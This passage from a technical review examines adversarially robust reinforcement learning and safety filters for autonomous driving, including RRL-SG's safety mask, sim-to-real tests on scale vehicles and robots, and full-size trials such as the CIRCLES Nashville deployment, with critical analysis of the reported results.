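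$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t+\beta J_\Delta\right],$$

$$J_\Delta=\alpha\sum_a\Delta_d(a)\,Q(s,a)-(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid s+\Delta_o)\big).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the false reading shifts the policy's action probabilities. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two disturbances, and $\beta$ sets their importance relative to the driving reward. The adversary minimises $J_\Delta$, so it seeks the false reading that most changes the policy's choice of action.

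During training, the car acts on true readings. False readings are used only in the learning formulas, to penalize the policy for reacting to them. In IGCARL and CARRL, by contrast, the simulated car carries out the wrong actions and the policy has to recover from them.

The critic gives one value per action, so $\Delta_d$ has to be a probability distribution over the five actions, although He and colleagues describe it as the worst case of the environment's dynamics. The worst distribution puts all the probability on the action with the lowest value. Suppose the best action is worth 9 points in two states. In one, a car is alongside and the worst action is worth −20 points. In the other, the lanes are empty and the worst action is worth 5. The adversary's term makes the second state more valuable, so training favours positions in which even a wrong action does little harm.

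This is a sensible precaution against wrongly executed commands, but the model keeps the probabilities of other drivers' behaviour fixed. Although the study calls it a "safe robust MDP", it has no uncertainty set of transition probabilities, so it gives no lower bound on the return in traffic that differs from the simulator's.

The study also argues that the critic's estimates converge, treating $J_\Delta$ as an addition to the reward and citing standard results. Those results assume that the reward does not depend on the estimates, but $J_\Delta$ contains $Q$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the errors are certain to shrink only if $\alpha\beta$ is below about 0.01. Even a valid proof that training converges would not show that the trained policy avoids collisions.

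The fourth component is a fixed rule, the safety mask. It calculates minimum gaps with a version of the RSS distance in which braking builds up gradually, and it gives some actions a probability of zero:

| Gap that is too short | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| To the car ahead | Accelerating |
| To the car behind | Braking |
| To a car ahead or behind in the left lane | Changing to the left lane |
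| To a car ahead or behind in the right lane | Changing to the right lane |

For lane changes, the mask enlarges the minimum gap by a fixed factor, because the distance may shrink during the manoeuvre. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. The mask is active in both training and testing.

### The simulated highway

He and colleagues trained each method five times in SUMO, for 400 episodes of up to 200 seconds, in traffic with a speed limit of 35 m/s. A new vehicle appeared with a probability of 0.12 per second. The tests used this traffic density, half of it and double it. In half of the tests, a trained adversary falsified the policy's readings.

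The comparison included three standard algorithms (D3QN, PPO and SAC) and OARL, an earlier method from the same group that trains against false observations. He and colleagues report these average numbers of collisions:

| Policy | Light traffic | Light, attacked | Normal traffic | Normal, attacked | Dense traffic | Dense, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 0.68 | 3.70 | 1.02 | 4.68 | 2.84 | 6.24 |
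| PPO | 0.88 | 7.86 | 1.32 | 9.02 | 4.24 | 9.92 |
| SAC | 0.06 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 4.14 | 0.72 | 6.42 |
| OARL | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 2.18 | 1.58 |
| RRL-SG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These appear to be collisions per ten episodes, since each evaluation covered ten episodes and a collision ends an episode. The averages and their spread are consistent with 50 such evaluations per column. If so, in dense traffic under attack, PPO crashed in 496 of 500 episodes, OARL in 79 and RRL-SG in none. As in the CARRL test, the true collision rate could still be about 0.6% despite 500 episodes without a collision.

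The traffic described as dense was less than half of what a single motorway lane can carry. Vehicles appeared with a probability of 0.24 per second, or about 864 per hour, compared with a lane capacity of roughly 2,000 per hour.

RRL-SG kept its clean safety record with little loss of speed. Under attack, it averaged 30.59 m/s in dense traffic, 4% slower than OARL, and was 9% slower than OARL in normal traffic. OARL earned slightly higher returns in light traffic, where it hardly ever crashed.

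The study also reports two measures of robustness, and both need careful interpretation. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's choices with true and false readings. In dense traffic it was 0.25 for PPO, about 0.001 for OARL and about 2 × 10⁻¹² for RRL-SG. A value this close to zero means RRL-SG's policy was almost certain of its choice, whichever readings it received. An adversary that learns from gradients gets almost no signal from such a policy, so it may have missed false readings that would have changed the policy's choice. A gradient-free search would be a better test.

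The second measure, meant to capture robustness to changing traffic, is 7.50 for RRL-SG, 12.73 for OARL, 16.11 for PPO and 39.60 for SAC, where lower is better. These figures average the standard deviations within each of the six conditions, so they do not measure how much a policy's performance drops when the conditions change. PPO looks more robust than SAC, partly because it failed consistently, even though its return fell from 179 in light traffic to 6 in dense traffic under attack.

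### Merging from a ramp

He and colleagues then ran the highway policies on an on-ramp with dense traffic, without further training. A merge counted as successful if the car reached the main lane without a collision:

| Policy | Success | Success, attacked | Speed | Speed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 98% | 87% | 18.28 m/s | 9.55 m/s |
| PPO | 98% | 91% | 16.90 m/s | 3.36 m/s |
| SAC | 96% | 94% | 14.82 m/s | 9.96 m/s |
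| OARL | 100% | 99% | 17.13 m/s | 17.02 m/s |
| RRL-SG | 100% | 100% | 24.10 m/s | 24.04 m/s |

The two adversarially trained policies had nearly the same success rates. PPO's success rate overstates its performance, because it slowed to walking or cycling pace under attack. RRL-SG's clearest advantage on the ramp was speed. Without an attack, it was 41% faster than OARL, although it had been slightly slower on the highway. The mask may have contributed to the higher speed, because it removes braking when another car is close behind, but the study does not examine this.

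### Which component prevented the collisions?

The published comparison does not test RRL-SG without the mask or without the adversary. Separating their effects would require four policies trained with the same learning algorithm, one with neither component, one with each alone, and one with both. The CBF-RL experiment used this design for its filter and safety reward. In the RRL-SG study, SAC roughly stands in for the policy with neither component and OARL for the one with only an adversary, though their algorithms differ from RRL-SG's in other ways. The study did not test a standard algorithm with the mask. If SAC with the mask had also avoided every collision, the adversary would have added nothing measurable to safety.

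In dense traffic, OARL had 2.18 collisions per ten episodes with accurate readings and 1.58 under attack, so false readings did not cause its crashes. RRL-SG had no collisions with accurate readings. Resistance to false readings cannot explain that difference, so the mask is the likelier cause. He and colleagues also credit the mask with the drop in collisions during training.

The benefit of adversarial training appears in the table's results under attack. In dense traffic, attacks raised SAC's collisions from 0.72 to 6.42 per ten episodes but did not increase OARL's.

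The paper says that the policy received falsified states during the attacks and that the mask takes the agent's state as input, but not whether this input was also falsified. If it was, the attack could have misled the mask as well as the policy, which would make the absence of collisions much more impressive. But if the mask received the true state, it would have acted like a second sensor that is never wrong, and the absence of collisions would be little evidence of how well the system drives with bad sensors.

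### A collision that the mask permits

The published rule does not support the abstract's claim that the mask guarantees collision safety in training and testing. Suppose the policy gives accelerating a probability of 60%, keeping speed 30% and braking 10%. If the car ahead is too close, the mask removes accelerating and rescales the rest, so the car has a 75% chance of keeping its speed and only a 25% chance of braking. RSS itself requires the car to brake in this situation.

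In some situations the mask makes a collision certain. Suppose the ego vehicle again travels at 20 m/s, 35 m behind a car doing 15 m/s. Another car follows 10 m behind it at 20 m/s, and in each neighbouring lane a car drives a few metres ahead of it, also at 20 m/s. The RSS values used earlier for cruise control require a gap of at least 32.9 m to the car ahead and 22.0 m to the car behind.

The follower is too close, so the mask forbids braking from the start. The cars alongside rule out both lane changes. If the policy maintains the car's speed at first, the gap ahead falls below 32.9 m in less than half a second, and the mask then forbids accelerating too. Keeping speed is now the only action left, so the car takes it whatever the policy has learned. Seven seconds after the start, it hits the car ahead at a relative speed of 5 m/s, even though all the sensors are accurate and no car has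 braked.

Braking at 2 m/s² would have matched the lead car's speed within 2.5 seconds and used only 6.25 m of the gap. The follower therefore has 5.75 seconds to drop back and make braking available again. SUMO's simulated drivers would usually drop back, because their driving model keeps a distance that depends on speed. This may be why the tests never produced such a crash. A real tailgater may not drop back. Under RSS, the following driver is responsible for keeping that gap, so the car in front has no reason to give up braking.

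A policy that always brakes when the gap is too short would also be unsafe, because its only braking action slows the car at just 2 m/s². If both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 22 m, and the lead driver brakes at 8 m/s², the lead car stops after 25 m. The ego vehicle, even if it brakes immediately, needs 100 m to stop but has only 47 m, and hits the stationary car at about 14.6 m/s. It would need a gap of at least 75 m to stop in time.

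The distance formula has another problem. In the original RSS rule, a negative result means that no minimum gap is necessary, but He and colleagues print the formula with absolute-value signs, which turn a large negative result into a large positive gap. Suppose the ego vehicle has just overtaken a lorry and is 40 m ahead of it, with the ego vehicle driving at 30 m/s and the lorry at 10 m/s. If the lorry brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle at 8 m/s², the formula gives 8.3 − 56.3 = −48 m, ignoring the time in which braking builds up. If the program uses the printed version, the minimum gap is 48 m, so the ego vehicle is not allowed to brake even though the lorry is falling further behind.

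In their conclusion, He and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees of robustness and safety to future research. The word "guarantee" in the paper's title is therefore based on the absence of collisions in the tests, not on a proof.

### Later work on the separate parts

*Toward Trustworthy Policy Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xiangkun He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents ARRL, which again learns against an adversary that disturbs both observations and dynamics. ARRL outputs continuous commands instead of choosing among five actions. The paper's abstract describes limits on how much the disturbances may affect the policy but does not mention a safety mask.

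At a simulated intersection, ARRL collided in 2% of episodes without an attack and 12% with one, while SAC's rate rose from 5% to 55%. On a ramp, ARRL collided in 12% of episodes without an attack and 13% with one. The tasks differ from those in the RRL-SG study, so these results don't provide the missing comparison. They do fit the same pattern, in which adversarial training limits the damage from false readings but doesn't prevent all collisions.

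Other groups have developed the components separately. Fan et al. and Wei et al. worked on stronger or better-timed adversaries. Lohrasbi's University of Waterloo thesis, *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), again combines attacks with a filter. Its attack makes a cruise-control policy treat a dangerous situation as safe. Its defence is a control barrier function that adjusts throttle and brake together and penalises the policy for proposing unsafe actions during training. This filter can command braking, which RRL-SG's mask never does. Lohrasbi first trains policies in SUMO, then continues training them in a simulator with more realistic vehicle dynamics.

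### Five seconds on a laboratory floor

For the physical test, He and colleagues used a Hunter, a low-speed wheeled robot from the Chinese company AgileX Robotics. It carried a lidar, two stereo cameras, eight ultrasonic sensors and a small onboard computer. They loaded the policies from SUMO without further training (zero-shot transfer) and let the robot cross an empty 8 m × 8 m area. Each run lasted 150 steps at 30 steps per second, or five seconds. In the attacked runs, the adversary began changing the readings at step 75, so the attack lasted 2.5 seconds.

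Without an attack, every policy drove straight. Under attack, the number of policies that turned, out of five trained with each method, was:

| Method | Policies that turned |
|---|---|
| D3QN | 5 |
| PPO | 4 |
| SAC | 5 |
| OARL | 1 |
| RRL-SG | 0 |

The adversarially trained policies clearly resisted the attack better than the others. The difference between OARL and RRL-SG is a single policy, which could easily be chance. With no other vehicles nearby, the mask should have had no actions to block, so the experiment mainly tests the learned policies.

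RRL-SG kept to a straight path because its policy gave accelerating a probability of 100.00% both before and during the attack. D3QN's highest-scoring action switched from accelerating to turning right. But in an empty room, a program that ignored all its sensors and always accelerated would have matched RRL-SG's result, so the test cannot show whether the policy copes with false readings or ignores its readings altogether.

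The robot also carried out the actions differently from the simulated car. A vehicle accelerating from rest at 1.47 m/s² for five seconds would travel 18 m, more than twice the length of the area. The robot covered at most about 8 m in that time, averaging no more than 1.6 m/s, compared with about 30 m/s on the simulated highway. A lane-change command made the robot turn, and it made thirty decisions a second instead of one.

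The experiment therefore shows that a policy from SUMO can run on a robot's own computer, which needed about 0.002 seconds per decision, and that the policy still preferred driving straight ahead with a different vehicle and sensors. It provides no evidence about collision avoidance, because the robot had nothing to avoid. If a second robot had been moving slowly ahead in the same room, the policy would have had to judge a distance and brake, and the mask would have been used.

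## Does training with disturbances help transfer? Tests on small vehicles

The Hunter robot drove on an empty floor. Other researchers have tested simulator-trained policies on small vehicles that had to merge with other traffic or steer around obstacles. Most of them disturbed the policy during training, expecting this to prepare it for the differences between the simulator and the physical world.

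### The argument for transfer

The reasoning behind this expectation is simple. Training finds the worst disturbance in a set, and the real world lies within that set, so the policy performs at least as well in the real world as it did in training. In symbols,

$$J(\pi,w_{\mathrm{real}})\ \ge\ \min_{w\in\mathcal{W}}J(\pi,w)\ =\ J(\pi,w_{\mathrm{train}}).$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\mathcal{W}$ contains every combination of vehicle, sensor and traffic behaviour that training allows, and $w_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the combination the adversary found. The inequality holds only if the real world belongs to $\mathcal{W}$, and the equality holds only if the adversary found the worst combination in $\mathcal{W}$.

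An adversary can miss the worst case in the uncertainty set, so a policy can earn a lower return in the real world than in training even when real conditions lie within the set. Fan and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they added random noise of size 0.05 to the readings of their left-turn policies. IGCARL's actions shifted by no more than 0.15, but DARRL's sometimes shifted by more than 0.2. They conclude that DARRL's resistance to errors chosen by an adversary does not carry over well to random ones, although training against a perfect adversary should have covered both.

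The real world can also lie outside the set. *Zero-Shot Policy Transferability for the Control of a Scale Autonomous Vehicle* (2023) lists slack in the steering, delayed actuation and complex sensor behaviour as effects that are hard to model. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that the CARLA simulator does not reproduce changes in tyre grip well, which makes policies unstable on slippery roads. Measurements don't always reveal such a gap. *Physical AI* notes that engineers cannot identify a physical parameter if different values produce the same trajectory. For example, a car that only ever brakes gently moves in the same way on dry asphalt and on wet leaves, so its data cannot show how hard braking would differ between the two.

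Training with a disturbance can still protect against a different kind of physical effect. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 3 m during a braking delay of 0.15 seconds, so a policy that leaves room for a 3 m error in the gap also has room for that delay. During a delay of 0.3 seconds, the vehicle travels 6 m, which is more than the policy allows for.

Even when the argument holds, it applies only to the average return, so it implies a limit on crashes only if the reward penalises them heavily. ADV-0's lower bound on real-world return also holds only if its traffic generator reproduces real traffic.

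### Randomly varied simulators

Domain randomisation needs no adversary. The policy trains in many versions of the simulator, with randomly chosen values for properties such as friction, mass, delay and lighting. The objective, as another survey called *Physical AI* writes it, is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\right],$$

where $\xi$ stands for the simulator's settings and $p$ for the distribution from which training draws them.

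This objective is an average over simulators, so, like an ordinary planner's objective, it can favour a fast policy that does well on many dry roads and badly on a few icy ones. Such a policy can have a good average and still do badly if the real road is icy.

According to the review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), domain randomisation can reduce every kind of reality gap, and adversarial training can reduce those in actuation, perception and dynamics. But randomising a simulator's parameters varies only what the simulator already models. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) therefore uses neural networks to add disturbances that depend on the robot's current state, and reports better robustness on a full-sized humanoid robot.

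### A roundabout in Delaware

Two early experiments took place in the University of Delaware's Scaled Smart City, an indoor model town at a scale of 1:25. The first, reported in *Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Remer and colleagues, 2018), used a single-lane roundabout. Four cars entered from the west, made a U-turn and left to the west. Three cars entered from the north and also left to the west, so the two groups got in each other's way.

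One learned policy controlled the acceleration of the first car in each group. The cars behind followed the intelligent driver model, the formula also used for simulated drivers in the CARRL study. In simulation, the policy learned to slow the western group so that the northern group could merge without stopping, much as traffic lights on a motorway ramp control merging.

Jang and colleagues trained one policy without disturbances and another with Gaussian noise in its readings and accelerations. They describe the noise as combining domain randomisation with adversarial perturbations, but no adversary chose it. Both policies then drove the model cars without further training:

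| Who led the groups | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-model cars | 15.71 s | 23.99 s |
| Policy trained without noise | 15.68 s | 20.62 s |
| Policy trained with noise | 14.81 s | 18.68 s |

The policy trained with noise merged consistently and without dangerous behaviour, while the one trained without noise caused collisions, including pile-ups, and often timed the merge badly. These results come from three runs per policy and a single run with the driver model. Jang and colleagues call the test relatively limited because the cars always started from the same line-up.

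The training noise was far larger than the laboratory's sensor error. Cameras located each car to within a millimetre, which is less than 2.5 cm at full scale, whereas the training noise in the two lead cars' positions had a standard deviation of 44 m. Jang and colleagues suggest that the policy treated delay, friction and mass as another form of noise, as in the braking delay example. They did not test noise in the readings and noise in the accelerations separately.

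### An adversary against random noise

The follow-up by Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, made that separation and added a learned adversary. It used the same roundabout, but with two to five cars from the north, two to eight from the west and random delays at the start. Three policies trained with Gaussian noise and three against the adversary, which could alter the accelerations, the readings or both. The results on the model cars were:

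| Disturbed in training | Time, random noise | Crashes / runs | Time, adversary | Crashes / runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerations | 23.1 s | 0 / 37 | 22.1 s | 0 / 23 |
| Readings | 23.0 s | 0 / 18 | 21.4 s | 10 / 26 |
| Both | 25.8 s | 0 / 26 | 22.1 s | 0 / 29 |

A policy trained without disturbances averaged 22.8 seconds over 32 runs and did not crash. With the driver model in every car, the average was 23.6 seconds over 47 runs, also without a crash.

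When training disturbed both accelerations and readings, the policy trained with an adversary was 14% faster than the one trained with random noise. The study's claim that adversarial training considerably improves transfer is based on this comparison. But among the policies that never crashed, the fastest one trained with an adversary was only 4% faster than the fastest one trained with random noise, and 3% faster than the one trained without disturbances. A difference of less than a second could come from random variation in the number of cars, since more cars take longer to clear the roundabout, and the study gives no margins of error.

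The disturbances also differed in size. The random changes to the accelerations had a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², while the adversary could change them by at most 0.1 m/s², so about 84% of the random changes exceeded the adversary's limit. The policy trained with random noise in both places slowed the western group excessively. Weaker noise might have avoided this, though equally strong noise in the accelerations alone did not have this effect.

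The ten crashes are too many to be due to chance. They happened because the policy accelerated especially hard and its two cars hit each other. The reward may have contributed, because it penalised delay, standstill, jerky driving and speeding but had no separate penalty for collisions. The adversary received the negative of this reward, which gave it more incentive to hold up traffic than to cause a crash, so training against it could make a policy faster without making it safer.

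Chalaki and colleagues tested only one trained policy per method. The 26 runs are good evidence that the policy trained against false readings was dangerous, but weak evidence about such training in general, because a second training run might have produced a safer policy.

The undisturbed policy's clean record also weakens the conclusion from 2018 that noise made transfer work. Chalaki and colleagues had changed the learning algorithm and the reward, and the number of cars varied during training. This variation is a form of randomisation and may have had some of the same effect as noise. Both studies are more than seven years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on the roundabout with equal disturbances and several policies per method.

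### Duckietown, a wheelchair and a bicycle

Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir studied adversarial robustness in the simulator of Duckietown, an education and research platform with small robots that drive on miniature roads. They attacked a lane-following policy that used camera images. Altering the images during training produced a policy that drove in circles, and tampering with the reward produced one that drove in the wrong direction. They did not test a defence, and they left tests on a physical robot to future work. Their results show that disturbances in training can also ruin a policy, depending on the adversary's goal.

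A physical test from September 2026 used randomisation but no adversary. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, Amano and Azumi (2026) trained a policy for the WHILL Model CR, an electric-wheelchair-type vehicle. The vehicle had to drive down a corridor, avoid a cardboard box 2 or 3 m ahead and come within 1 m of a marker at 4.5 m. The policy received only 64 × 64 pixel camera images, and the vehicle's top speed was 0.3 m/s.

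Amano and Azumi first made the simulator more accurate by recording the real vehicle's movements and adjusting the simulated friction, damping and control settings to match. On a figure-eight course that they had not used for the adjustment, the average position error fell from 0.85 m to 0.11 m. During training they also varied the starting position, the position of the box, and the brightness and colours of the images.

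The vehicle avoided the box in every physical trial without further training, and began to swerve at different points depending on where the box stood. Amano and Azumi do not report how many trials they ran. They did not test a policy trained without randomisation, so the success could be due to the more accurate simulator, the randomisation or the ease of the task.

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares policies trained with and without randomisation. In simulation, both survived about equally often. On the physical bicycle, the policies trained without randomisation caused strong vibrations and immediate falls. Randomisation was therefore necessary for this robot, although the simulated results did not show this. The difficulty was balancing on a rough trail rather than dealing with other traffic.

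### Worst-case training against domain randomisation

The closest physical comparison on cars comes from Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*. They used 1:10-scale cars that sent one another their positions by Wi-Fi. Their method trains an extra network to estimate the return under the worst false readings, so it prepares for the worst case without running an adversary. The full system also includes a barrier-function filter and simulated communication delays. On a miniature three-lane highway, the numbers of collisions were:

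| Training | No obstacles | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Worst case, no filter | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Worst case, with filter and delays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Worst-case training appears slightly better than domain randomisation, but Smith and colleagues do not report the number of trials. For all eight versions they tested, they also list the same collision counts on a second track, a two-lane oval, as on the first. Separate physical tests would be very unlikely to produce identical counts, so the results need independent confirmation.

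In their simulated tests, the order is reversed. With a fixed communication delay over 50 episodes, the policy with domain randomisation had 10 collisions and the worst-case policy without the filter had 42. A version with neither worst-case training nor the filter had 45, so worst-case training on its own made little difference. With the filter and training on delayed messages, the number fell to 2. The filter seems to have prevented most collisions, as the safety mask did in RRL-SG, but its formal guarantee did not cover everything in the simulator, since two collisions remained.

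Legged robots provide further evidence for adversarial training. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, argue that random variation does not find a policy's specific weaknesses and that too much of it degrades performance. Their adversary disturbs sensor readings and actions but, like CARRL's, attacks only at selected moments, because constant attacks can make a robot move too cautiously. They report more robust movement on a physical Unitree G1 robot. However, staying upright on difficult ground is a dynamics problem that involves no other drivers.

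### What a small vehicle leaves out

When a car's size and speed are scaled down together, its braking distance shrinks faster than its size. A full-size car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² stops in 8.3 m. A 1:25 model with the same grip, travelling at the corresponding speed of 0.4 m/s, can stop in 1.3 cm, which corresponds to 33 cm at full scale. Relative to its size, the model can stop in one twenty-fifth of the distance, so a late decision that would cause a crash on a road may do no harm in the laboratory. At ten decisions per second, the wheelchair travelling at 0.3 m/s moves 3 cm between decisions, while a car at 20 m/s moves 2 m.

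Mass also matters, because a loaded van brakes and corners differently from an empty one, and its weight shifts between the wheels during hard manoeuvres. Small test vehicles rarely carry a varying load, and they usually drive indoors on a floor with constant grip, without rain, fog or low sun. In the Delaware tests, the policy did not need sensors on the car because the cameras in the room supplied every position.

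The roundabout test's largest omission was human drivers. A formula with a little random variation controlled the following cars, and the policy had trained with the same formula. When the leading car slowed to let others merge, the cars behind it waited. On a street, some drivers would overtake, close the gap or stop to wave someone in, and the policy's training included none of these reactions.

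## Full-size vehicles on test tracks and public roads

In 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities working with car makers, put 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville during the morning rush hour to smooth out stop-and-go waves. These waves form in dense traffic when drivers brake slightly too hard and the drivers behind them brake harder still. The cars shared the road with human drivers, which model cars rarely do. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, call the experiment the largest of its kind as of 2023.

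### A hundred cars in rush-hour traffic

The test ran for five mornings, from 14 to 18 November 2022, on two fixed routes around a four-mile stretch of highway that roadside cameras covered completely. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the consortium trained more than 150 drivers. The automation controlled only the speed, so the drivers steered and remained responsible for the car. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* describes the fleet as 100 Nissan Rogues, while *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists Nissan, Cadillac and Toyota models.

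A central server sent a suggested target speed to each car over the mobile network, and software in the car controlled how the car followed it. The server relied partly on commercial traffic data that were about three minutes old and averaged over road segments of 500 to 800 m. A stop-and-go wave usually moves backwards through traffic at 15 to 20 km/h, so it travels 750 m to 1 km in three minutes and may reach a different segment before the data arrive. The server corrected for this delay and used the positions and speeds that the test cars reported every second.

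The learned policy trained in a simulator that replayed recorded drives on the same highway. It received a reward for low fuel consumption by its own car and by the simulated human-driven cars behind it. Its training included no adversary and no uncertainty set.

Jang and colleagues developed two versions of the policy. One chose the acceleration directly. In simulation, they wrapped it in a rule that overrides the policy and brakes at 3 m/s² whenever

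$$\frac{d}{\left(1+\frac{4}{30}\right)v+1-v_{\mathrm{lead}}}\ \le\ 6\ \text{s},$$

where $d$ is the gap, $v$ the ego speed and $v_{\mathrm{lead}}$ the speed of the car in front. This is a time to collision with the ego speed deliberately exaggerated. Without the exaggeration, the rule would never intervene between two cars at the same speed, even if they were only a metre apart. At 30 m/s it now enforces a gap of 30 m. In the car-following example, with 20 m/s, 15 m/s and a gap of 35 m, the threshold is 52 m, so the wrapper brakes at 3 m/s², while the barrier filter required only 1.67 m/s².

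A second override accelerates the car when the gap becomes very large (more than 120 m at speeds up to 20 m/s). Otherwise the policy could save the most fuel by stopping. The reward also penalises the policy for triggering either override so that it learns not to depend on them, much like the safety reward in CBF-RL.

The wrapper does not guarantee that the car will avoid a collision. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the lead driver brakes at 6 m/s², the wrapper reacts at once but brakes at only 3 m/s², so the cars collide after about 4.5 seconds at a relative speed of 13 m/s. Jang and colleagues describe the overrides as a soft constraint and note that the cars had many other failsafes on the road.

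The deployed version set the speed and following gap of the car's factory cruise control, as a driver does with buttons on the steering wheel, instead of choosing the acceleration directly. If the policy set a speed of 30 m/s behind a car doing 15 m/s, the cruise control would still slow down. This arrangement resembles a safety filter, since the learned policy can affect the brakes only through an established controller. But it comes with no proof of safety, and its protection depends entirely on the cruise control and the driver.

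The deployed policy combined a controller for congestion with one for fast traffic. In simulations where 4% of the vehicles were automated, it performed as follows with two versions of the speed-planning software:

| Simulated traffic | Miles per gallon, no automation | Miles per gallon, deployed policy | Change in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 | 34.6 | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 | 46.0 to 49.2 | −2% |
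| Free-flowing | 36.9 | 36.8 | Less than +1% |

The saving was large only where there was a traffic wave to smooth. Used alone, the congestion controller would also have saved 25 to 29% of the fuel in free-flowing traffic, but by lowering the average speed by 28 to 34%. Switching to the other controller avoided this slowdown.

The Berkeley members of the team later estimated from the camera recordings that energy use on the real highway was 15 to 20% lower around the controlled cars. They used a model of fuel consumption and cautioned that precise measurement from so much video is difficult. The consortium tested several controllers during the week, some learned and some based on mathematical models, and could change them from day to day. An effect measured over all five days therefore can't be attributed to the learned policy alone.

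The experiment is good evidence that a learned policy can run on many cars in ordinary traffic, but weak evidence about safety, because its purpose was to improve traffic flow and every car had a trained driver.

### Keeping a conventional planner in reserve

A factory cruise control limits what a learned policy can do at any moment. Dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning, published in 2023 by Zhong Cao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan, instead limits the situations in which the car uses the policy at all. The car uses a conventional planner by default and switches to the learned policy only where the data collected so far give enough confidence that the policy would do better.

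Suppose the default planner averages 8 points in a certain situation, and the learned policy has averaged 9 there, with a standard deviation of 4 points between drives. After 25 drives, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the learned policy's true average is 7.7 points, so the car keeps the default planner. After 100 drives with the same average and standard deviation, the lower end is 8.3 points, so the car switches to the learned policy. Because the learned policy gets control only after enough evidence has accumulated that it is better, more training should never make the car perform worse than it would with the default planner.

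Cao and colleagues evaluated the method in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they demonstrated at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. They report that the method matched or outperformed the default planner at every stage. Like a robust MDP, the method evaluates the learned policy by a pessimistic value. But it compares the policy with a default planner instead of planning for the worst-case traffic, so it remains exposed to any danger that the default planner does not account for. The comparison also covers average reward rather than rare failures.

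### A truck that does not brake as commanded

An experiment with a heavy truck came closer than the Nashville and Beijing tests to isolating the effect of a robustness method on safety. In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary barrier filter with one that allows for disturbances in the truck's response. Each filtered the commands of a hand-designed controller on a truck of the heaviest US weight class, driven without a trailer.

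The disturbance here came from the truck's actuation system, which did not deliver exactly the acceleration that the filter requested. If the ego vehicle in the car-following example always brakes 0.5 m/s² less than commanded, the barrier function $h=d-1.5v$ falls 0.75 m/s faster than the filter calculates. An ordinary filter with a rate constant of 0.5 per second then keeps $h$ above −1.5 m instead of above zero.

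The robust filter asks for more than the ordinary condition requires:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -0.5\,h+\frac{1.5^2}{k}.$$

The left side is the rate of change that the filter calculates without the disturbance, 1.5 is the effect of the acceleration on $h$, and the designer chooses $k$. With $k=6$, the filter brakes 0.25 m/s² harder and $h$ can fall only to −0.75 m. With $k=3$, it brakes 0.5 m/s² harder, which cancels the shortfall, and $h$ stays at or above zero. A larger disturbance may cause a larger violation, but the violation has a known bound, a property called input-to-state safety. To avoid needless braking, the designer can make $k$ increase with $h$, so that the margin matters only when the truck is close to the safety limit.

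In the experiments, disturbances undermined the ordinary filter's guarantee. Alan and colleagues measured them and designed a robust filter that kept the truck safe without giving up performance. The comparison is useful because both filters ran on the same truck, but it provides no evidence about learned policies. A loaded trailer or worn brakes would also change the disturbances from those measured.

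### Checking each plan against legal traffic

City traffic requires a check of whole manoeuvres, whereas a barrier condition covers one distance at a time. The online verification method of Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff calculates every position that other road users could reach without breaking traffic rules. The car may start a planned manoeuvre only if both that manoeuvre and a fallback manoeuvre following it avoid all of these positions. If the next plan fails the check, the verified fallback takes over, as with a predictive filter.

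The researchers tested this filter on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The car executed only safe manoeuvres, even with a planner that ignored all other road users. Such a planner made the test demanding, but the surrounding traffic was a recording and could not react to the car. In related work on fail-safe motion planning, Pek and Althoff also drove an actual vehicle with this kind of check.

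The car is guaranteed not to cause an accident as long as its measurements are correct and other road users obey the rules, so the guarantee does not cover a driver who runs a red light. These tests used conventional planners, not learned ones.

### From the CARLA simulator to a delivery van

Some of the most detailed published results for a learned policy on a full-size vehicle come from *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). The team trained the policy entirely in CARLA and ran it on an electric Ford E-Transit van without further training. They tested it on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin, on 23 December 2025. A safety layer limited the speed to 15 km/h, and a safety driver was ready to take over.

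The policy had learned from a perfect top-down map of its surroundings, which exists only in a simulator. For the van, the researchers had to produce a similar map from one forward-facing camera. A neural network labeled each pixel of the image as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, and a geometric formula projected the labels onto the ground as if the road were flat.

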